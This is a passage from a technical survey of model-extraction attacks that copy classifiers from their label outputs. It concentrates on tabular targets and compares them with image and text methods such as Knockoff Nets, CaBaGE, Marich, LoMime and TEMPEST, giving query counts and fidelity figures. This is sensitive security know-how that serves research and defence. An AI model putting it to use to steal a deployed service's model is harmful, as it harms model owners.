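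Carlini and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 neurons. Measuring the weights took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and finding the active sides took about 8.5 more. These times exclude sorting the bends by neuron, which they say would take weeks if done naively. They also assumed perfect recovery of the earlier layers when attacking each new one, and computed the slopes symbolically instead of finding them by bisection. The images have 3,072 inputs, so if each bisection takes 30 labels, measuring both slopes at a single bend would take about 184,000 queries. The deeper layers can need millions of bends.

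The attack also does not recover the output layer, which has no ReLU neurons. *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Canales-Martínez and Santos, 2025) gives a method for recovering that layer and keeps the whole attack polynomial.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the claim that the attack takes only polynomially many queries. The attack works only if every neuron switches between active and inactive on inputs the attacker can reach, but in trained networks they found neurons that didn't switch through a large number of queries. Leaving out a neuron that is always inactive does no harm because it outputs zero, but one that is always active affects every later layer. It causes no bends, so the attacker can't measure its weights, and leaving it out introduces errors that stop the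 attack. The number of queries needed to see some neurons switch grows exponentially with the network's depth.

The remedy infers the missing neuron's effect from bends caused by the next layer. The copy's parameters may differ from the original network's, but it gives the same outputs as long as the neurons classed as always active or always inactive stay that way. The difference has almost no effect on fidelity for ordinary inputs.

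*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the sorting of bends by several orders of magnitude by replacing a slow matrix calculation with simple products of vectors. It also extends the attack to a small convolutional network, a type designed for images. The shortcut relies on random vectors in many dimensions being nearly at right angles. This is less true for tables with few columns, because the typical cosine between two random vectors is about 0.02 in 3,072 dimensions and 0.3 in ten. But small networks also have fewer bends to sort, so the shortcut matters less for them. Two more papers appeared in September 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, which covers convolutional networks whose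 architecture the attacker doesn't know.

### What this means for tabular models

A small network on numeric columns looks easier to copy than an image classifier. With ten columns, measuring the slopes on both sides of a bend takes about 540 labels, compared with 184,000 for the image classifier. Copying a hidden layer of 20 neurons requires measuring at least two bends per neuron, which takes at least about 21,600 labels. Neurons that never switch should also cause fewer problems in shallow networks. An owner whose service accepts numeric rows at full precision shouldn't rely on label-only access to prevent an exact copy.

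Many tabular services don't meet those conditions, which retraining doesn't require. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can send any real number in any column, and that all arithmetic is high-precision. A form that takes incomes in whole thousands and housing status from a list doesn't allow the tiny steps needed to measure a slope. Their experiments, like those of Chen, Dong and colleagues, used image data or randomly generated networks, so how well the attack works on real tables is still unknown.

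None of this carries over to tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees (which add up scores from many small trees). Their output is constant within each box formed by the splits, and it jumps at the edges. Each piece of the boundary is perpendicular to a feature's axis, so its slope is known in advance and gives no information about the trees' votes. A split affects the labels only where it changes the overall result. In a forest of 101 trees voting on two classes, one tree's vote matters only where the other 100 are tied 50 to 50.

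Ten features with nine cut-offs each give ten billion boxes, and the attacker can query only a tiny fraction of them. The surrogate must predict the labels of the rest from the regularities that the ensemble learned. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that attackers would get only coarse copies of ensembles, but they did not test this.

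## Why can methods built for image and text models not be reused unchanged?

Researchers developed most retraining attacks for image classifiers and some for text classifiers. As with tables, the attacker loops through sending inputs, collecting labels and training S. But image and text attackers get their queries, and much of the information built into S before training, from sources that are not available for tables.

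### Where image attacks get their queries

The simplest source of queries for copying an image classifier is a large collection of public photos. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) copied four image classifiers by querying each with 60,000 random pictures from pools of 1.2 million and 550,000 images. The copies reached 81% to 96% of the targets' accuracy. One target recognised 200 bird species, only about two of which were among the labelled classes of the larger pool. Its copy still classified 68.0% of test photos correctly, compared with 76.5% for the target. These copies learned from full probabilities. When a target for everyday objects returned only labels, its copies reached 76% to 84% of its accuracy. Orekondy and colleagues did not measure fidelity.

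An attacker with only a few images can make more by altering them. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used labels alone and started with, for example, ten images of each handwritten digit. They trained a neural network on the labels, then calculated which small change to each pixel would most raise the network's score for the image's label. These rates of change are the surrogate's gradient. The new query is

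x′ = x + λ · sign(gradient)

where λ is a small step, the same for every pixel. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues wanted a surrogate for designing images that would fool the target, and designed the method to trace decision boundaries rather than to maximise accuracy. According to *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, copies made this way are much less accurate than those from other attacks.

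A data-free attack on an image model trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures. *CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses eight generators and two copies of the target.

1. The generators produce 1,000 pictures.
2. The attacker keeps 250 of them, favouring those on which the two copies disagree most and balancing the classes that the copies predict.
3. The target labels the 250, and both copies train on the answers and on stored earlier ones.
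4. The generators adjust to produce pictures on which the copies disagree more, and the loop starts again.

Generators replaced random pixels as the source of queries because random pixels work only on simple tasks. *MAZE* (2020) reports that a copy trained on noise queries reached 0.11 times the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is about as good as guessing among that dataset's ten classes of small photos.

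### How text attacks work

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied text models without real training data by querying them with either Wikipedia sentences or random sequences of words. One target classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. With 67,349 queries, which would have cost about $62, the copy trained on random words agreed with the target on 92.8% of real review sentences, and the copy trained on Wikipedia agreed on 94.9%. Training on only the predicted labels for the Wikipedia sentences lowered agreement to 94.2%.

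Nonsense queries work because S starts from a model already trained on language. The target and S both began as BERT, which Google had trained on a large amount of text, so S needed to learn only the task. Krishna and colleagues tested how much this matters on a model that answers questions about a passage. They scored answers with F1, which measures overlap with the correct words from 0 to 100. With Wikipedia queries, a copy that started from BERT scored 86.1, and a smaller network without pretraining scored 58.9. The smaller network scored 79.5 when it learned from the target's answers to real questions, so it was large enough for the task but could not learn it well from unnatural queries.

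The table gives results that these attacks achieved from labels alone.

| Target | Queries | Number of queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object (Orekondy and colleagues) | public photos | up to 40,000 | 76–84% of the target's accuracy |
| Film reviews, 2 classes (Krishna and colleagues) | Wikipedia | 67,349 | fidelity 94.2% |
| Sentence pairs, 3 classes (Krishna and colleagues) | Wikipedia, altered | 392,702 | fidelity 80.9% |
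| CIFAR-10, 10 classes (Rosenthal and colleagues) | generators | 8 million | fidelity 91.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes (Rosenthal and colleagues) | generators | 10 million | fidelity 70.5% |

The generator results depend heavily on the query budget. With 250,000 queries on CIFAR-10, CaBaGE's copies classified only 26% and 33% of test photos correctly, compared with 94% and 85% for their targets. Published budgets can also be too low. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the code for IDEAL, an earlier attack, sent the target flipped and cropped versions of each picture but counted them as one query, so the true number of queries on CIFAR images could be 162 times the reported number.

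More recent attacks start from a generator that already makes realistic pictures. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) reached 52.1% agreement on photos of house numbers with only 2,000 queries. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) uses the same kind of generator against targets that return only labels.

### Tables have no public pool

Any photo can be resized to fit an image classifier, and any sentence can be given to a text classifier, but a lender's tabular classifier accepts only rows with its own columns. Another lender's published data might include income but not debt ratio, or might record debt as an amount instead of a ratio. Marich, a 2023 method that picks informative queries from a public pool, therefore can't be used on a tabular classifier until someone supplies a pool with matching columns.

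Even for images, the query pool has to resemble the task's images. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) reports copying a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. Queries from CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photos, gave a copy with 93.5% accuracy, while photos of house numbers gave at most 66.6%. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes copying a medical image classifier that was 85.7% accurate by querying it with everyday photos or a different kind of medical image. The copies were only about 35% to 40% accurate.

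Some tables do have a partial substitute. Census records are public in many countries, and hospitals measure blood pressure in much the same way everywhere. An attacker may also hold a few genuine rows, which Magara and colleagues use instead of a large public pool.

Researchers can also unintentionally remove the problem by giving the attacker data from the right population. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) describes running the Knockoff Nets procedure with 20% of a dataset whose other rows trained and tested the target. An auditor reading a comparison of tabular attacks needs to know where the Knockoff Nets queries came from before taking the score as evidence about an outsider.

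The best rule for choosing queries may also be the opposite for tables. With a mixed pool that included the target's training images, Orekondy and colleagues did best when they favoured pictures the target was confident about. Favouring uncertain pictures did worse, because the target was mostly uncertain about pictures unrelated to its task. Krishna and colleagues also trained better copies on nonsense questions that five versions of the target answered alike than on questions they answered differently. In a table of valid rows, a row the target is uncertain about is usually close to the decision boundary, where a label is most informative. A selection rule tuned on photos could therefore make a tabular attack miss its best queries.

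### Columns have no natural order

Word order carries meaning in text, and neighbouring pixels in an image usually belong to the same object. Image networks use this relation between pixels by looking for the same small patterns, such as edges, everywhere in a picture. The copies in Knockoff Nets began as networks that had already learned such patterns from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos.

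Image models look for patterns that shuffling a photo's pixels would destroy. The order of columns in a table doesn't matter in this way, so a lender could swap the income and debt columns in every loan application without changing the prediction problem. The information lies in combinations of columns, which can be anywhere in the table. *TabKD* (Pereira, Khadka and Lei, 2026) therefore generates queries that cover combinations of values from every pair of columns.

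Image researchers also enlarge their training sets with changes that shouldn't affect the label, such as flipping a photo of a dog. No change to a row is safe in this way. A tiny increase in an applicant's income, from 29.9 to 30.1, turns a refusal into an approval. An attacker who assumed the label stayed the same would train S on the wrong one.

### Some queries are invalid

An image classifier will label any grid of pixel values, and a text classifier will label any string of words, but a loan form may reject an age of 19 with 30 years of employment. The rejected query reveals a rule of the form but nothing about M, and it may still count towards the query budget or attract attention.

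Gradient steps are also a problem because they change every input by the same amount. For an applicant with an income of 30 (thousand) and a debt ratio of 0.2, a step of λ = 0.1 raises the income to 30.1, which is a negligible change, but raises the debt ratio to 0.3, halfway to M's limit of 0.4. The attacker has to scale the step to each column, which requires knowing how much each column normally varies.

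Changing each input value by a small step is meaningless for categorical columns. If the surrogate stores housing status as three yes/no columns, an owner is (1, 0, 0). The step can turn this into (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which is not a housing status. Rounding to the nearest valid status gives owner again, so if the other columns also round back to their original values, the attacker uses a query to get a label they already have.

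Krishna and colleagues point out that searching for inputs near the decision boundary works for images but doesn't carry over to text, because words are discrete. They tried a comparable search that swaps words and had limited success. Tables can contain both continuous and discrete features, so an attacker can bisect income but must try housing statuses one at a time.

### Units and codes may be unknown

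Pixel values conventionally run from 0 to 255, so someone attacking an image model knows the range of every input in advance. The columns of a table have different ranges, which an attacker may not know. Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues (2021) argue in *First to Possess His Statistics* that earlier data-free attacks avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker can scale queries exactly as the target does.

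Reusing an image method without rescaling its values can waste the entire query budget. Suppose an attacker uses a method that draws every value between 0 and 1, and sends those values to the lender as incomes in thousands. No applicant would earn more than one thousand, so M would refuse them all. Ten thousand queries would return the same label, and S would learn to refuse everyone.

If the service accepts values in ordinary units and rescales them itself, the attacker can send valid queries without knowing the rescaling formula. They need only a plausible range for each column, and they can choose a different scaling for S. Copying is harder when the interface requires values that the owner has already rescaled, or unexplained codes such as 1, 2 and 3 for housing status. The attacker can still learn how M treats each code, but can't apply S to real applicants until they work out which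 code means "tenant".

### Tree targets have no gradient

Many tabular targets are trees or tree ensembles, whose output changes only at a split, so attacks that need the target's gradient don't work on them. Papernot and colleagues use only the surrogate's gradient, so the target M can be a tree as long as the surrogate S is a neural network or another smooth model.

The attack in *Data-Free Model Extraction* instead estimates the target's gradient by changing each query slightly and comparing the returned probabilities. On the lender's tree, changing an income from 50 to 50.01 leaves the output unchanged, so the estimated gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the generator no guidance. The same happens with a neural network that returns only labels, since a tiny change rarely flips a label. Label-only image attacks already work around this problem. CaBaGE does so by training its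 generators on the disagreement between its two copies, which requires no gradient from the target.

So in the label-only setting, trees hinder querying less than they first appear to. The remaining difficulty is that the copies must supply gradients to guide the generators, so they are usually neural networks, which fit the square corners of a tree's boundary poorly. In Pereira and colleagues' experiments, where the targets returned probabilities, a small network agreed on average with neural network targets on 95.0% of test rows, with random forests on 88.6%, and with boosted trees on 87.3%. But it agreed with TabTransformer, a neural network with a different design, on only 87.2%, so missing gradients can't fully explain the lower agreement. An attacker can also use networks to choose the queries and then train a tree ensemble on the stored answers.

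Evidence from images is a poor guide to tabular data. Rosenthal and colleagues say it is still unknown how well methods like theirs work on data other than images, or when some classes are much rarer than others. Fraud and loan-default data are tabular and often have one class much rarer than the other.

### What tables make easier

The attacker's largest advantage with tabular data is that it can have few columns. Papernot and colleagues note that querying every possible input would give an attacker a copy of the target, but dismiss this as impractical. The number of possible 28 by 28 pixel images with 256 shades per pixel has 1,889 digits, while a form with 12 yes/no questions has 4,096 possible rows. At 50 cents per 1,000 queries, an attacker could buy the label of every row for about two dollars, and the resulting list would be a functionally equivalent copy of the classifier.

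Most tables are too large for that, but query budgets are still small compared with those of image attacks. Pereira and colleagues gave each earlier attack they tested 9,600 queries, on tables with 14 to 30 columns. CaBaGE used more than 800 times as many on CIFAR-10 to reach 91.0% fidelity. These budgets are only roughly comparable because the tabular targets returned probabilities and had only two classes.

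A tabular classifier's boundary is also often a threshold on a single column. If M's income limit is 30 at one debt ratio, it is probably also 30 at nearby ratios, and the attacker can check this with a few queries. An image classifier's boundary depends on thousands of pixels at once, so finding one point on it gives the attacker little information about the rest of the boundary.

A small decision tree takes a fraction of a second to fit, so the attacker can retrain the surrogate after every few queries. Attackers copying an image model usually have to query in large batches because each update takes much longer.

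### Do pretrained tabular models change this?

Tables now have a rough counterpart to BERT in TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables. It takes labelled rows as context and predicts the labels of new rows without changing its weights. An attacker could supply D_S as the context and have a surrogate immediately.

With TabPFN, the surrogate S no longer starts from nothing, which weakens one contrast with images and text. But BERT's pretraining captures what words mean, which is why a BERT surrogate could learn so much from nonsense sentences. TabPFN's pretraining captures general regularities of tables, such as how strongly a few columns tend to determine the label. It doesn't cover the lender's columns, their units or which combinations of values the form rejects, and it supplies no rows to send. TabPFN may reduce the number of labels the attacker needs, but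 the attacker still has to work out which queries to send.

The contrast would weaken further if the target were a public pretrained model with the owner's rows as context. The attacker could download the same model and would lack only the rows, much as Krishna and colleagues' attackers shared BERT with their targets. Attackers can also learn about those rows, since *TabPATE* (2026) reports that they could infer whether a particular record was in such a model's context even when the model returned only labels.

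## How do attackers choose queries when they hold some real rows?

An attacker with a few real applications can alter them to make thousands more, but the query budget covers only some of these. Many aren't worth querying, because the attacker can already guess their labels. Attackers have used three rules from active learning to choose which rows to send: query rows where S's prediction is uncertain, spread the queries out, and query again near rows that S got wrong.

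### Which labels are worth a query

S gives each row a probability for every class, so the attacker can work out how unsure S is without querying M. Least confidence scores this uncertainty as one minus the highest probability, and margin uses the gap between the two highest. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, uses all the probabilities. It is zero when S is certain and highest when every class is equally likely.

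With two classes, the three scores rank rows in the same order, but with more classes they can disagree. Suppose S gives three classes probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1% for one row, and 40%, 30% and 30% for another. Margin sampling sends the first row, because its top two probabilities are only one percentage point apart. Entropy sampling sends the second, which has an entropy of 1.57 bits, compared with 1.07 for the first.

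None of the three scores picks out rows that S misclassifies with high confidence. Suppose the lender's surrogate, which ignores debt, gave probabilities. Its probability of approval would be close to 0.5 for applicants near its income threshold of 31, and close to 1 for an applicant with an income of 80 and a debt ratio of 0.7, whom M refuses. The attacker would not query that applicant, and would discover the debt rule only if one of the queried rows near 31 had a high debt ratio.

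Spreading the queries out makes this discovery more likely, because varied queries will eventually include someone with a high income and a high ratio. It also avoids near-duplicates. The 100 rows on which S is least confident may all be versions of one applicant with incomes between 30.9 and 31.1, and the attacker could infer most of their labels from a few.

When M refuses the applicant with an income of 80, the attacker learns that S is wrong about that applicant. Sending M similar applicants shows how far the refusals extend.

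### Choosing from a public pool

*Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) combines these rules in an attack that needs only labels. The attacker chooses queries from a large public pool of images or texts.

They aim for more than fidelity. They call two models distributionally equivalent if, however the queries are generated, the pairs of query and answer follow the same distribution for both models. They measure the gap with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and derive an upper limit for it:

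divergence ≤ average loss between M and S − entropy of S

The loss is high when S gives a low probability to M's answer. Karmakar and Basu conclude that the attacker should query rows where S is uncertain and where S and M differ most, then retrain S to reduce the loss.

The limit fails for a target that returns only labels. Suppose every query is the same applicant, M always predicts refusal, and S gives refusal a probability of 90%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.105, but the right-hand side, which should be at least as large, is 0.105 − 0.325 = −0.220. The proof assumes that S's predictions are never more uncertain than M's because S was trained on M's outputs, which is false here, so the support for the method comes from its experiments.

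The attack runs in rounds:

1. Send a few hundred random rows from the pool to M and train a first S on the labels.
2. **Entropy.** Score every unused row in the pool and keep the B rows with the highest entropy.
3. **Entropy gradient.** For each of these rows, compute how S's entropy would change with a small change in each feature. Sort the rows into groups with similar gradients, one group per class, and keep a share γ₁ of the rows, choosing those near the centres of the groups.
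4. **Loss.** Find the rows already labelled by M on which S does worst. Keep a share γ₂ of the remaining candidates, choosing those closest to these mistakes. The attacker can't compute the loss on the candidates themselves because M hasn't labelled them yet.
5. Send the remaining γ₁γ₂B rows to M, add the answers to the training set, retrain S and return to step 2.

The filters run from fastest to slowest, so the entropy filter handles the whole pool. Choosing 100 images from 4,500 took 1.8 seconds by entropy, 10.6 by gradient and 41.6 by loss.

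The printed formulas don't quite match this description. The gradient filter's formula adds up the squared distances from a row to every group centre, so the rows with the smallest totals cluster near the average of all the centres instead of spreading out. The loss filter has the same flaw. If S's two worst mistakes are at incomes of 30 and 70, a candidate at 50 scores 20² + 20² = 800 and a candidate at 30 scores 0² + 40² = 1,600, so the candidate at 50 is selected even though it is far from both mistakes. LoMime repeats both formulas. Using the distance to the nearest centre or mistake would fix them, and anyone rerunning either attack should check what the code does.

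Karmakar and Basu compared their method with random choice from the same pool. With 1,863 images of letters as queries, their copy of a logistic regression that classifies handwritten digits was right on 74.0% of test digits, compared with 46.9% for random queries. With 8,429 queries to a photo classifier, the figures were 56.1% and 40.7%. Four standard active-learning methods reached between 37% and 42% on the same photos, so none did much better than random choice.

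Karmakar and Basu tested their method only on image and text classifiers. The surrogate's agreement with the target ranged from about the same as with competing methods to about 30% higher. The advantage over random queries almost disappeared when the surrogate for the photo classifier began as a network already trained on photos, reaching 71.7% with their method and 70.5% with random queries.

### Choosing from altered copies of real rows

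Oksuz and colleagues adapted this method to tables by replacing the public pool with altered copies of the attacker's own rows. They took the way of altering rows from AUTOLYCUS. LoMime's loop has six steps:

1. Send the auxiliary data D_A to M and train a first S on the labels.
2. Copy D_A α times.
3. Alter every copy by changing each feature with probability ρ. A yes/no feature flips. A numeric feature gets random noise, scaled to how much that column normally varies and kept within its allowed range. No copy may repeat another copy or a row already in D_S.
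4. Apply the entropy, gradient and loss filters, which cut the candidates to B, then γ₁B, then γ₁γ₂B rows.
5. Send these rows to M, add them to D_S with their labels, and retrain S.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out or S reaches the desired fidelity.

Each round alters a fresh copy of D_A, the attacker's real rows, rather than queries from earlier rounds, so every candidate is one set of alterations away from a real row.

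Oksuz and colleagues set α to 4 and both γ₁ and γ₂ to 0.5, but do not give B. Suppose B is 400 and the attacker holds 1,000 rows. Four copies of each row make 4,000 candidates, and the entropy filter keeps the 400 for which S's predictions are least certain. With 100 classes, the gradient filter sorts these into 100 groups and keeps 200 rows. The loss filter keeps the 100 closest to S's worst mistakes. M labels those 100, and D_S grows from 1,000 rows to 1,100. The other 3,900 candidates take computing time but use no queries.

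At that rate, a budget of 10,000 queries lasts 90 rounds, and a budget of a million lasts 9,990. B can't exceed the number of candidates, so at most a quarter of them reach M, or 1,000 rows per round in this example. A million queries therefore takes at least 999 rounds, and the entropy filter would remove nothing if B were that large.

The probability ρ of changing each column needs tuning for each table. According to Oksuz and colleagues, a value that is too low keeps the queries close to D_A, and one that is too high produces unrealistic rows that provide little information. They used 0.10 for a table with 446 columns, 0.08 for one with 600 and 0.005 for one with 6,170, which changes an average of about 45, 48 and 31 columns per row.

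Flipping every column with the same probability can distort rows that are mostly zeros. Suppose a row has 40 ones and 406 zeros. With a flip probability ρ of 0.10, about four of the ones become zeros and about 41 of the zeros become ones. The altered row has about 77 ones, nearly twice as many as the original. Every value is valid, but the row may not resemble any real record.

### What LoMime's queries achieved

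Oksuz and colleagues tested the attack on three tables that privacy researchers often use: Location (places people visited), Purchase (shopping records) and Texas Hospital (hospital stays). Location has 30 classes and the other two have 100 each. Each target was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The attacker held about a tenth as many real rows as the target was trained on.

| Table | Target's training rows | Queries | Queries per training row | Fidelity |
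|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1,600 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.474 |
| Location | 1,600 | 10,000 | 6 | 0.769 |
| Location | 1,600 | 100,000 | 63 | 0.913 |
| Purchase | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.592 |
| Purchase | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.727 |
| Purchase | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.962 |
| Texas Hospital | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.548 |
| Texas Hospital | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.780 |
| Texas Hospital | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.886 |

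The best scores took between 63 and 100 queries for every row the target was trained on. The paper's abstract describes this budget as equivalent to testing about 1% of the training samples, meaning testing them with the earlier label-only membership test, which needs about 10,000 queries per person. Testing 1% of Purchase's 10,000 training rows that way takes a million queries.

The attacker makes all those queries by altering a small number of real rows. For Purchase, a million queries means about 1,000 altered versions of each of 1,000 rows. Oksuz and colleagues say an attacker could in principle start with invented rows, but would probably need more queries and risk sending unrealistic ones.

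The effect of extra queries differs between tables. For Texas Hospital, each tenfold increase in queries roughly halves the share of rows on which S and M disagree, from 45% to 22% to 11%. For Purchase, the first tenfold increase lowers it from 41% to 27%, and the second to 4%. Oksuz and colleagues suggest that Purchase is easier because its columns are redundant and its labels depend on them in a more structured way. They tested only three budgets per table, too few to predict the effect of another tenfold increase.

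Oksuz and colleagues did not compare the three filters with a random choice from the same altered rows, so these results don't show how much the filters contribute. The fidelity could come mostly from the number of queries and the real rows they were made from.

### Does careful selection beat random choice?

*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) has the most direct test on tabular data. The target was a logistic regression on census records with 68 features, and it returned only labels. One attacker sent random rows from a pool of real records. Another used ActiveThief, a 2020 attack that sends the rows for which the surrogate's predictions are most uncertain. The table gives the share of held-out rows on which the surrogate and the target disagreed, averaged over 20 runs.

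| Queries | Random rows | ActiveThief |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| 50 | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.02% |

After five queries, the uncertainty of S is not yet a useful guide, and choosing queries by it does slightly worse than choosing at random. By 1,000 queries, choosing by uncertainty gives a fidelity of 99.4%, compared with 97.6% for random choice, so S disagrees with the target a quarter as often. This gain matters most to an attacker who needs S to be right near the boundary. The target was linear with two classes, which is the easiest case for selection, and the result may not hold for a tree ensemble.

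Research on ordinary active learning is less encouraging. *probly* (2026) compares methods for estimating a model's uncertainty. On tabular data, none of them beat an ordinary model with margin sampling, and most did not beat one with random sampling. *When, Where, How* (2026) reports larger gains for TabPFN on eight tables, measured by agreement with the true labels after correcting for chance. With 2% of the available rows labelled, TabPFN reached 56.6% of the score it got with all of them labelled when rows were chosen at random, 57.7% with margin sampling and 63.4% with the best method. With 10% labelled, the figures were 78.4%, 81.9% and 84.5%. Choosing varied rows helped most at the start of labelling.

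Query selection should work better for an attacker than these results suggest. Uncertainty sampling draws most of its queries from near the boundary, where true outcomes are noisy but M's labels are consistent.

Magara and colleagues tested query placement on six tables, with targets that returned probabilities. Like LoMime, the attack they started from makes its queries by altering rows it already has, which can leave distant regions unexplored. They added two steps:

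- Combine the columns of two rows, or change some values in one. Discard results too far from the original real rows, then send those furthest from the rows already collected.
- Bisect between two rows that M labels differently, using eight queries per pair.

Together, the two steps raised fidelity by 3.3 percentage points on average. Fidelity rose by 5.9 points on the four tables with numeric columns but fell by 1.7 points on the two with only categorical columns, which have no intermediate values to search. An attacker who sees only labels could use both steps, except for a filter that keeps a new row only if M is more than 80% confident about it.

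### How much comes from the real rows?

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* tests whether an attack's success could come from the data the attacker already has. Its baseline attacker holds a random part of the target's training set, sends those examples to the target without any selection rule, and trains on the answers. On CIFAR-10, the copy classified 79.2% of test photos correctly with 10% of the training data and 92.1% with half of it, compared with 95.5% for the target. On a text task that compares pairs of sentences, the corresponding figures for the copies were 77.9% and 81.9%, compared with 83.6% for the target.

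Queries from other sources helped mainly when the attacker had little real data. They improved the copy's accuracy by up to 50% when the attacker had 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, but by at most 1.4% when the attacker had half of it. Sophisticated active learning adds little by comparison. In work that the paper cites, it improved CIFAR-10 results by at most 7% when 5% of the data had labels, and by at most 5% when 10% did.

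Another experiment tested why extra queries help. The researchers changed the target so that it gave consistent but wrong answers to any query it was not confident about, which covers most inputs unlike its training data. The extra queries became much less useful, and the attackers' accuracy often fell to or below the baseline attacker's. The effect was weaker for some of the text queries, which resembled the real data. Queries unlike real data are useful only if the target treats them in a way that carries over to real data. The same should apply to LoMime's altered rows, since a row with twice the usual number of ones may fall in a region where an attacker learns little from M's labels about how it classifies real people.

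Attack comparisons often mix the effect of the attacker's data with the effect of the rule for selecting queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) places ActiveThief among attacks that assume the attacker has data from the same distribution as the target's training data, or a similar one. In Gaikwad's comparison, both attackers drew from the same pool, so only the selection rule could explain the gap between them.

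The findings in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* concern accuracy on images and text, and LoMime's results suggest that they don't extend to fidelity. With 100,000 queries, the Texas Hospital copy was nearly as accurate as the target on test rows (50.6% against 51.3%), but the two models still disagreed on 22% of rows. Another 900,000 queries raised the copy's accuracy by 0.6 points and its fidelity by 10.6. An attacker who wants a model that predicts well may need little more than real rows and their labels, but one who wants to reproduce M's particular mistakes has to keep querying, and the choice of queries is then more likely to matter.

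One could measure what LoMime's filters add by rerunning the loop with the same D_A and budget but drawing each round's queries at random from the altered copies.

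## How do attackers make queries when they hold no real rows?

LoMime's attacker can send a million queries because each one is an altered copy of a real record. An attacker without real rows has to invent every query from what the service reveals about its columns, often just their names and the values they accept. The simplest method is uniform sampling, which draws a random value from each column's range, independently of the other columns.

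### What uniform sampling wastes

Drawing each column independently can produce rows that describe impossible people. Suppose a form asks for age (18 to 80) and years of employment (0 to 50), and nobody starts work before 16. If both values are drawn uniformly, about 37% of rows have more years of employment than the age allows. With five such pairs of columns, only about 10% of rows would be free of contradictions. If the form accepts the contradictory rows, the attacker uses queries to label applicants who can't exist.

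Sampling from wide ranges wastes queries even when every row is possible. With the lender's classifier M, only rows with a debt ratio of at most 0.4 give any information about the income limit of 30. If the attacker sends 1,000 uniform rows with incomes up to 100, the gap between the highest refused income and the lowest approved one among the low-debt rows will average about 0.5. If the form accepts incomes up to 1,000, the gap will average about 5, because a tenth as many rows fall near the limit. Rare rules are even harder to copy, because uniform rows often miss them altogether.

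### Drawing rows from published statistics

Summaries of a population are often public even when its records are private. Statistics offices publish average incomes, and medical studies report the average blood pressure of a group of patients. Tasumi and colleagues turn such summaries into queries in an attack called TEMPEST, which has two versions:

- If the attacker knows a column's mean and variance (a measure of how widely its values spread), they draw values from a normal distribution, the bell curve, with that mean and variance.
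- If the attacker knows only the lowest and highest values, they draw uniformly between them.

The attacker generates all the rows in advance, sends them to the target and trains S on the answers. Tasumi and colleagues define the target's answer as a list of probabilities, so their results don't show how well this works when the target returns only labels. A label-only attacker could still send the same rows, because the choice of rows doesn't depend on the answers.

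Generating queries from the mean and variance gave higher accuracy and fidelity than using the minimum and maximum on all four tables tested. The minimum and maximum are sensitive to a few unusual people. If 10,000 applicants have a mean income of 50 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20, one more applicant earning 1,000 barely moves the mean and raises the standard deviation to about 22. But that applicant could make the range ten times as wide, and most uniform draws would then fall on incomes that almost nobody has.

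The attacker had very good statistics in these experiments. Tasumi and colleagues split each table into five parts and used one to train the target, three to test the copy and one to compute the "public" statistics. For categorical columns in the Adult census table, they picked values from real rows. The table below gives the fidelity of copies made without adding real rows to the queries.

| Table | 20 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries |
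|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.4% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| Cancer | 89.2% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| Diabetes | 85.7% | 94.8% | 93.8% |

The fourth table, Arrhythmia, has 279 columns and 16 classes but only 452 rows. Fidelity was 34.4% after 76 queries, 55.1% after 380 and 70.4% after 1,900. Replacing a tenth of the queries with real rows raised these figures by 6 to 10 points. On the other three tables, real rows changed fidelity by less than a point once the attacker had sent 100 queries. Real rows therefore help most when a table has many columns and classes. On Adult, 400 extra queries of the same kind added less than a point of fidelity, so an attacker who wants a closer copy probably needs a different kind of row.

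TEMPEST still draws each column separately. Suppose the published figures for the form above are a mean age of 40 (standard deviation 12) and a mean of 12 years of employment (standard deviation 9). About 21% of the rows would have more years of employment than the age allows, and about 9% would have a negative number of years. The attacker can redraw both kinds of row, but only after noticing the rule that connects the two columns.

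Tasumi and colleagues also tested TEMPEST on images of handwritten digits, where neighbouring pixels depend strongly on each other. After 37,500 queries, its copy agreed with the target on 36.2% of images. An attack from the 2019 paper *PRADA*, which started with real images, reached 95.8%. Few tables have columns as closely linked as pixels, but the result shows that drawing each column separately can fail badly when columns depend on each other.

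### Matching the target's scale

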